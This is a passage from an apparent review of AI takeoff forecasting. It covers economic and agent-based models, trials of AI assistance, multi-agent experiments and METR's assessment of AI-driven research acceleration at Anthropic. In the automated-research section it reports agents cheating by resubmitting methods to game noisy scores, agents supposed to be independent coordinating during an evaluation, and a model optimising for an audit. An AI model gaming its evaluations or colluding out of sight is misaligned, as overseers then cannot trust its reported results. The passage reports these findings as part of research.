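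A forecaster of takeoff would have to rebuild the model first. It holds productivity constant, so no improvement in AI could speed up its growth. Sudden change is a problem for related models too. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports an average error of only 0.42 percentage points for Austrian growth in normal years. Given the pandemic restrictions as an input, that paper's model produced a fall of 4.6% in the first year, against a real fall of 6.6%. It then recovered far too quickly, with output about 7% above the baseline after two years, while the real economy was still about 1% below its level before the pandemic. The model's firms fill any gap in the market as soon as they can, whereas real firms had to deal with broken supply chains and nervous customers. A simulation with similar firms would probably have companies adopt AI too fast.

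### Workers who change occupation

Many studies of AI and jobs score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, then count the people in high-scoring occupations. The count leaves out what those people do next, which Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues included in an agent-based model of American workers published in 2021.

The model described in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) takes as input the number of workers in each occupation, the probability that the occupation will be automated, and a network, represented as a table, of how likely workers are to move from each occupation to every other. Automation changes the demand for labour in each occupation, so employers dismiss workers in some occupations and open vacancies in others. The model tracks employment, unemployment and vacancies in every occupation until the labour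 market reaches a new steady state.

An example shows why the result can differ from a count of exposed jobs. Suppose that 1,000 clerks and 1,000 drivers lose their jobs, so that both groups add equally to the count. The clerks can move into occupations with 1,500 vacancies and few other applicants, but the drivers can move only into warehouse work, which has 400 vacancies and 600 laid-off workers of its own. If all 1,600 applicants for warehouse work have the same chance, 250 drivers find work and 750 do not. Competition from the drivers also raises the number of warehouse workers who stay unemployed from 200 to 450.

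*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, includes a map of American occupations in which similar ones cluster together, such as those in production, construction and building maintenance. The review warns that heavy job losses in an important cluster could close off people's usual routes to other work. A government that knew which clusters were at risk could direct retraining towards occupations outside them.

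Networks like this are useful for judging who would lose out in a takeoff and who would be next, but they are little help in estimating how fast it would come, because the modeller supplies the automation probabilities. The table of moves is also based on past data, and AI could change which moves people make, for instance by letting people with little training do work that once required years of it.

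A modeller could also have a language model play each worker or investor instead of writing rules by hand, and Farmer suggests using language models to imitate how real people decide. This would partly address the complaint about hand-picked rules, but somebody would still have to check that the simulated people act like real ones. A hindcast would be a poor check because a language model playing an investor in 2007 would have been trained on accounts of the 2008 crash, and may reproduce the crash from that training rather than by deciding as real investors did.

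*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) presents AI-Work, a simulated online labour market in which the competing agents represent AI workers rather than people. It models a possible future market in which AI systems sell their services, so its evidence would not carry over directly to human workers, who have living expenses and can't be copied.

### Simulations of takeoff itself

A few hobbyists have tried to simulate takeoff directly. In one program, a civilisation works on many separate projects, and finished projects speed up others. The programmer wanted to answer critics who say that the argument for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a single thing. The program has many different skills and tools, and progress still tended to explode, even with a fixed budget and a fixed number of scientists. In a few runs, progress looked steadily exponential for a long time before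 it took off. The programmer had not examined the results systematically.

The way the bonuses combine determines whether growth in a model like this becomes explosive. Three possible rules illustrate this for a civilisation that starts by finishing one project a year.

| Effect of each finished project | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 101 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work becomes 1% faster than it was just before | 68 projects | 463 | infinite |
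| Work speeds up by 1% of its original pace | 64 projects | 170 | 173 |
| Work becomes 1% faster, but the next project is 1% harder | 50 projects | 100 | 101 |

The first rule gives a finite-time singularity, the second gives roughly exponential growth, and the third gives neither. Even when technology is split into many projects, growth therefore still depends on the balance between feedback and diminishing returns. As with the recombination models, the first two rules would be hard to tell apart using past data, because their results differ by only four projects after 50 years.

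In another program, an AI searches a landscape of possible designs, in which height stands for intelligence. An algorithm for drawing artificial mountains generates the landscape. At every step, outside progress makes the AI 0.1% more intelligent. The AI climbs towards any higher point next to it, then searches everything within a certain distance for a better design. The more intelligent it is, the farther it can search.

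The program ran once on each of 14 landscapes, which had between one and eight dimensions. Nine runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step, though one of those was probably invalid because its grid had the wrong size. In one run, a single jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent.

The jumps follow from two assumptions, that the AI's search range grows with its intelligence and that the landscape has more than one peak. Suppose that the AI stands on a peak of height 10 and can search 10 squares in each direction, and that a peak of height 40 lies 15 squares away. The AI stays where it is for about 400 steps, while outside progress slowly widens its range from 10 squares to 15. Then it finds the higher peak, becomes four times as intelligent at once, and can search 60 squares. The AI would stay on its first peak forever if its range did not grow with intelligence, and it would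 climb without jumps if the landscape were a single smooth slope.

There is little reason to think that real AI designs are laid out like mountains. The programmer pointed out that most possible designs are worthless, whereas artificial mountains have many middling heights, and later wrote that they no longer endorsed the analysis much. The program is still useful for showing that anyone who expects sudden jumps has to believe that much better designs exist, that gradual improvement can't reach them, and that a slightly better AI could find them.

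Neither program is really agent-based, because each has only one civilisation or one AI. A simulation with several competing developers could include their reactions to one another, which the growth equations leave out, but its results would be very sensitive to its rules. Suppose two companies each take four months to build a model, plus two more if they test it for safety. Company A begins one model ahead, both start their next model on the same day, and each decides whether to test a model when it starts building it.

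If a company skips safety testing only when it is behind, B skips it once and draws level, and after that both companies test every model. If a company also skips testing when it is level with its rival, the two are level after a year, and from then on neither tests anything. This one change to the rule permanently cuts the generation time by a third, so each company releases three models a year instead of two.

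Even the order in which the program runs its instructions matters. Under the second rule, both companies release a model on the same day at the end of the first year. If the program lets A choose before it records B's release, A acts as if it is ahead and keeps testing. Axtell and Farmer note that modellers still understand little about how to choose between schemes for updating agents. A simulation of a developer race would therefore need evidence of what companies do when a rival catches up, such as records of how long they tested each model and what their competitors had just released.

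No agent-based model appears to have a record of forecasting AI capability. A modeller could begin one by simulating the leading companies from data up to the end of 2024, forecasting their spending on chips and the time horizons of their models for the next two years, and comparing the errors with those of a simple trend line. The Austrian model roughly tied in a test of this kind. A model of AI developers would have a better chance of beating the trend in a period when companies changed their behaviour, because a trend line cannot represent such changes.

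## Experiments on AI assistance and on groups of AI agents

A simulation of AI research needs figures for how much AI adds to a researcher's output and how well many AI workers divide a problem among themselves, both of which can be measured in controlled experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the research loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Trials of AI assistance measure the first link. Experiments with groups of agents provide evidence about the second, which depends partly on λ, the exponent in Jones's equation that describes how much extra researchers help. The third link involves β, which describes how fast research gets harder, and a trial that lasts a few days can't measure that.

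### Trials with software developers

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task. AI tools cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, got the opposite result. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

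The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools date from early 2025. METR (2025), which ran the trial, considered the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. That misjudgement is a reason to be careful with surveys of AI companies' staff, and METR (2026) also warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

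METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

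A trial can miss a large effect of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds no effect. This problem had already appeared in the 2025 trial, where a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less accurate as AI improves.

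METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI and does the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a language model extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

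The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but the comparison between models matters more for forecasting takeoff. Burtsev's recursive gain, for example, depends on how much a rise in capability speeds up research. To estimate it, METR would also have to measure the difference in capability between the two models. Each 1% increase in efficiency would raise a researcher's output by about 0.4% if Fable 5 were four times as efficient at research work as Opus 4.6, but by 0.85% if it were only twice as efficient.

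### Research with a score, and research without one

AI agents can also do the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and posted the results to a shared forum.

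The agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks. The score was zero unless a method improved every benchmark, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

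Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only through measurement noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

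In a fairer comparison, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance added little on these tasks.

One of the experiments comes close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, and it improved the model's alignment rather than its ability to do research.

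AI does much worse when nobody can calculate a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

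The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between people and models also depends on which pairs the test includes. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which might explain the difference.

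Judgement matters most when a laboratory can run few experiments. Suppose it can test only one proposal from each of 100 pairs, and only the better one in each pair would work. Picking at random would yield 50 successes, Fable 5's judgement 60, and the researchers' judgement 77. If the laboratory could test all 200 proposals, it would not need judgement to choose between them. Chen's agents may have been able to do well without good judgement because their tests were quick. Five agents ran about 150 tests in two days. If each test had taken a week, the same search would have taken 30 weeks.

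### More agents on the same task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of AI teams, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The five arrangements were a single agent; several agents working independently, with a program joining their answers; several agents with a coordinator that handed out and checked their work; agents debating as equals; and agents debating as equals with a coordinator. Every arrangement had the same total budget of about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The table shows how the success rate changed relative to a single agent.

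| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The average change across all the team arrangements was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a building game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the materials, and used much of its budget on messages.

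Using a team of agents rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because there was less room for improvement, since an agent with an 80% success rate can't improve by more than a quarter. The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold. That figure is an estimate of wasted work based on the agents' transcripts, and their failure rate on the tasks was only 18% higher than a single agent's.

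Larger teams spent more effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. One agent needed about seven turns. The fitted curve implies 157 for a team of ten, though this is an extrapolation because the curve is based mostly on small teams. Even if all ten agents worked at once, each would take about 16 turns, so the team would finish later than one agent alone. In tests with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

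*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number for teams that build web applications, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. A team of eight may still use more tokens in total than a smaller team. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 400,000, use per agent halves but total use quadruples.

### From team size to λ

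None of these numbers is an estimate of λ. Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, so each extra agent left less of it for the others, whereas λ describes what happens when extra researchers bring extra effort. An AI company could also avoid most coordination overhead by running thousands of small teams on separate problems, in which case λ would depend mainly on how often the teams duplicated one another's work.

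Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each team picks one at random. Ten teams try about 9.6 different ideas and 20 teams try about 18, so doubling the number of teams nearly doubles the progress, and λ is 0.93. But 100 teams try about 63 different ideas and 200 teams try about 87, so λ falls to 0.45. If every team could see what the others had tried, λ would stay at 1 until the ideas ran out. λ therefore depends on both the number of teams and how they communicate.

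Chen's experiment offers some evidence on duplication and sharing. The agents working on sycophancy achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with their shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run. The agents also had similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. Requiring the agents to propose something new raised their novelty scores above those of the human ideas. This requirement improved the results of the behaviour audit for power seeking but worsened them for sycophancy.

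The random choice in the example also assumes that the teams act independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives reason to doubt this, since METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly separate agents had coordinated during an evaluation.

Growth models usually set λ to 1, which causes no error as long as λ stays the same after automation. In Jones's equation, long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/β, so the ratio can be estimated from historical data but λ itself cannot. Davidson and his co-authors' value for software research implies that λ and β are equal, but both could be 1 or both 0.5. If both are 0.5 and AI researchers have a λ of 0.7, the ratio rises to 1.4 and fully automated software research accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If their λ is 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.6 and progress slows.

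Forecasters therefore need to know whether AI agents duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. Chen's setup would be a good starting point. Experimenters could run it with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, give each agent the same amount of compute, and measure how long each group takes to reach the same score. If doubling the number of agents cut the time by 30%, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast and λ would be about 0.5. Repeating the test with human researchers would show whether AI agents differ from them.

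### From short tasks to research programmes

Evaluators already use short tasks to judge how AI would affect a whole research programme. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR's own testing, done during ten business days of access, used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

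Speeding up one task usually speeds up the whole project by less. If work like that in METR's pilot takes up 40% of a project, making it 1.8 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.2 times as fast. Success on checkable tasks is also weak evidence about the rest of the work. In the update that reported the 3.6-month doubling time, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

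These failures are good evidence that people still have to do part of the research, but they can't show how much that part slows the rest. Chen and colleagues expect progress on alignment to slow as the remaining faults become visible only in work that lasts for days. They think feedback is easier to get in capability research, so that research may slow less.

A company could get closer to an answer by randomising whole projects instead of tasks, giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one for several months. If similar projects typically differ in length by a factor of two, detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up would take about 90 projects. Teams with the older model would also have to do without the other teams' discoveries, or the trial would underestimate the newer model's benefit.

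## Records from AI companies: how strong the research loop is

Nobody has published a trial that randomises whole research projects inside an AI company. The companies' own records are the next best evidence because they cover entire research programmes. They show how fast models improve, how many people and chips go into improving them, and how much of the work AI does. But they don't separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, uses the publicly available figures to estimate the strength of the research loop.

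### Three responses multiplied together

In Cunningham's model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity. AI progress keeps accelerating with staff and compute held fixed if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the loop, and it does the same job as Burtsev's reproduction number.

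The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. If progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues used a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that the same capability needs a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Research staff and chips had also roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.

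Cunningham and his co-authors measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assumed that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute, so they used 6.5 for the last term.

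They had almost no evidence on the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. If the other two terms are 1 and 6.5, each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

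For a rough idea of the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. (The engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the two ends of the comparison don't quite match.)

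### How easily the answer changes

Anson Ho of Epoch AI later estimated algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from about 15% per point to about 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough to reach it. The table shows the strength of the loop for different gains in research productivity over the same 16 points.

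| Gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if algorithms improve threefold a year | Strength if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.6% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8-fold | 14% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Some evidence favours the higher estimate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders usually estimate this progress by subtracting the effect of extra compute from the total rise in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. If outsiders overestimated compute most for the newest models, they subtracted too much and underestimated algorithmic progress. But part of the faster progress may come from faster growth in research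 effort, which would bring the return back towards 1.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey, and developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's own survey of technical workers also distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. If AI builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the work is ten times as fast, but it adds very little value if the team would otherwise have done without the dashboard.

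A fourfold gain for engineers also means less than a fourfold gain for research, because research needs experiments as well as people. If the two count equally and compute for experiments stays the same, quadrupling what people get done only doubles research effort. The second row of the table then applies, where the loop stays below the threshold at either rate of algorithmic progress.

Another way to estimate the middle term, without surveys, is to multiply two numbers: how much extra AI labour a one-point rise in the ECI is worth, and the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates of the first range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, or about a quarter to reach the 7% threshold.

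No company has published that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at 2% or at 80%. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that AI has become much more useful to its researchers, but we can't tell from it how close the company is to the threshold.

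### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than its rivals have. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by mid-2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat but began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

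Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles under every standard economic model (Kwa 2026). For example, if coding and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work raises output 2.8-fold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the code is a strong one, since AI often writes longer code than a person would.

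There is less evidence on research judgement. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The lead is modest, but the comparison covers choosing what to try next, a part of research that coding statistics leave out.

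### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a company's records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The records covered training, compute, headcount and AI use, and included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to test those models itself.

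METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks has been twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

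The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. But outsiders who see only released models may miss some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the recent internal models.

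METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

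Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that this information could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show which of the last two columns in the table above is closer to the truth. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's independence makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's own, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

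Two versions of an Anthropic report suggest how much the published figures can leave out. According to Brinsa, the public version, from August 2026, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but described it as plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

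### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

Progress can double in speed even if the loop is well below the threshold. If staff and compute grow at steady rates, a loop of strength s eventually makes capability grow 1/(1−s) times as fast as it would without feedback, so a strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate. This is the same multiplier as in the growth models.

METR's figures give a rough estimate of s, the strength of the research loop. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 1.67, which corresponds to s = 0.4.

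| Pace relative to before | Pace without AI's contribution | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 |

The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that the feedback has since had its full effect. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated, and after a year it could look the same as a loop that had levelled off there.

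They should diverge later, because a one-off boost from AI wears off. If the return to research is 1 and algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, suddenly doubling research effort makes algorithms improve twice as fast at first. The easier ideas then run out sooner, so the speed-up shrinks to 1.4-fold after six months and 1.2-fold after a year. If AI has kept Anthropic's pace doubled, the boost from AI must have kept growing.

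Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concludes that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from algorithms. If researchers' work and experiments count equally in finding better algorithms, a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. Allowing for the easier ideas running out raises the estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

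The match with the staff's reports is weak support, since similar surveys have been badly wrong before. The first step also depends on how much past progress came from compute. If algorithms already accounted for four-fifths of that progress, which would fit Kaplan's remark that they dominated, algorithms would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and researchers would have to get about five times as much done.

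Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that the acceleration will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a much stronger claim than the doubling. A tenfold gain for researchers is a 3.2-fold gain in research effort if experiments count as much as researchers' work. If that gain came over the same 16 ECI points as before, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the strength of the loop is 0.47. At that strength, progress would settle at a faster steady rate rather than keep accelerating. For Cotra's extrapolation to hold, either algorithms must be improving much faster than threefold a year, or research must respond more and more strongly to better AI.

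### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam uses the same model but reaches a much lower figure. He argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham's other values, that corresponds to a gain in research productivity of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold.

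Naam's main reason is that AI research gets harder as it advances. Companies have kept a steady pace only by spending exponentially more, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra uses the same fact to argue that AI's help must already be very large. They agree that ideas get harder to find but disagree about how much AI is helping.

METR's assessment came out less than six weeks after Naam's article and is the best test of it so far. Naam's range for the loop's strength, 0.1 to 0.2, would make progress 11% to 25% faster. METR's central estimate implies 67%, but the estimate based on all developers implies 30%, just above Naam's range. Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubled pace is consistent with that, although it is a larger change than many forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold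 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Compute and people as bottlenecks

Naam's estimate would be more plausible if a shortage of compute were about to weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and most of the rest went to experiments. Compute for experiments could become scarce because AI can increase the number of researchers far more quickly than a company can add chips.

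How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. Suppose each accounts for half of research spending and the compute for experiments stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double research effort. At 0.8 they could raise it up to 16-fold, and at 1 there would be no limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

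METR's finding is some evidence against the lowest values of the elasticity. If algorithms are improving at least 2.25 times as fast as before, as in the calculation above, research effort has more than doubled relative to its old path, which an elasticity of 0.5 would not allow. This argument fails if Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments unusually fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is not quite the same as compute for experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

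Algorithms may also need larger training runs to be effective. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic gains beyond the level of training compute have no effect. If training compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50, doubling the quality doubles capability, but doubling it again adds nothing until the company trains a larger model.

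They also give a reason why this may not apply in future. Companies looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of the same chips. Recent experience at Anthropic fits this more optimistic view. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

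People could be the bottleneck too. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research output depends on how much work AI can do and how quickly it takes over the tasks that still need people. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between AI tasks and human tasks is 0.5, and each 1% of progress lets AI take over 0.3% of the remaining human tasks. Research output then rises by only 0.6% in the long run, even if AI labour rises by 1%. With a return to research of 1, the strength of the loop would be 0.6. AI would have to take over human tasks at least 1.7 times as fast for the strength to reach 1.

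### Narrow and broad capabilities

Benchmarks such as the ECI may not measure the capabilities that matter for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving its own training software while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm rose much more slowly.

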